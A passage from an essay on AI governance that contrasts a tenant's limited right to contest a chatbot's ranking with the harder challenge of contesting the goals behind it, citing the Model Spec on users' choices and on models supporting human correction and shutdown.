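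Instructions give people the most say of any entry here, because users can partly decide what the model aims at when it works for them. This is something like the personal say that Cederborg wants for everyone, but only the person using the model has it. If the tenant's landlord asks a chatbot to rank applicants for a flat, he gives the instructions and the tenant has no place in the chain of command. She may be able to contest the ranking afterwards, depending on the law where she lives.

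If she wins, the landlord may have to reconsider her application, but the model will rank the next applicant in the same way. Many successful challenges may eventually persuade a company to change its rules, and a court can sometimes force it to, but the right itself guarantees neither result. A right to contest an AI's output therefore does not include a right to contest the goals that produced it, and the fisher needs to make that harder kind of challenge.

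Today's models still differ from the coalition's AI in important ways, including how they treat predictions of people's wishes. The Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), allows a model to point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". In Yudkowsky's terms, the Spec has the model explain a short extrapolation to the user and then leave the choice to her.

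The Spec also directs models to support human efforts to correct them or shut them down. OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their documents and retrain their models, so an objection to a model's values can still have an effect years after its release. By contrast, the fisher might have to object before the coalition switched its AI on. Rewriting a document does not guarantee a change in behaviour, since Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, but the company can keep revising and retraining.

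The tenant also has options that the fisher lacks. She can apply to another bank, and the governments she lives under can regulate the companies, even if she cannot vote where she lives. But the power to revise a model's values belongs to the company that made it, and the company can refuse if she asks for a revision, until a law changes this.
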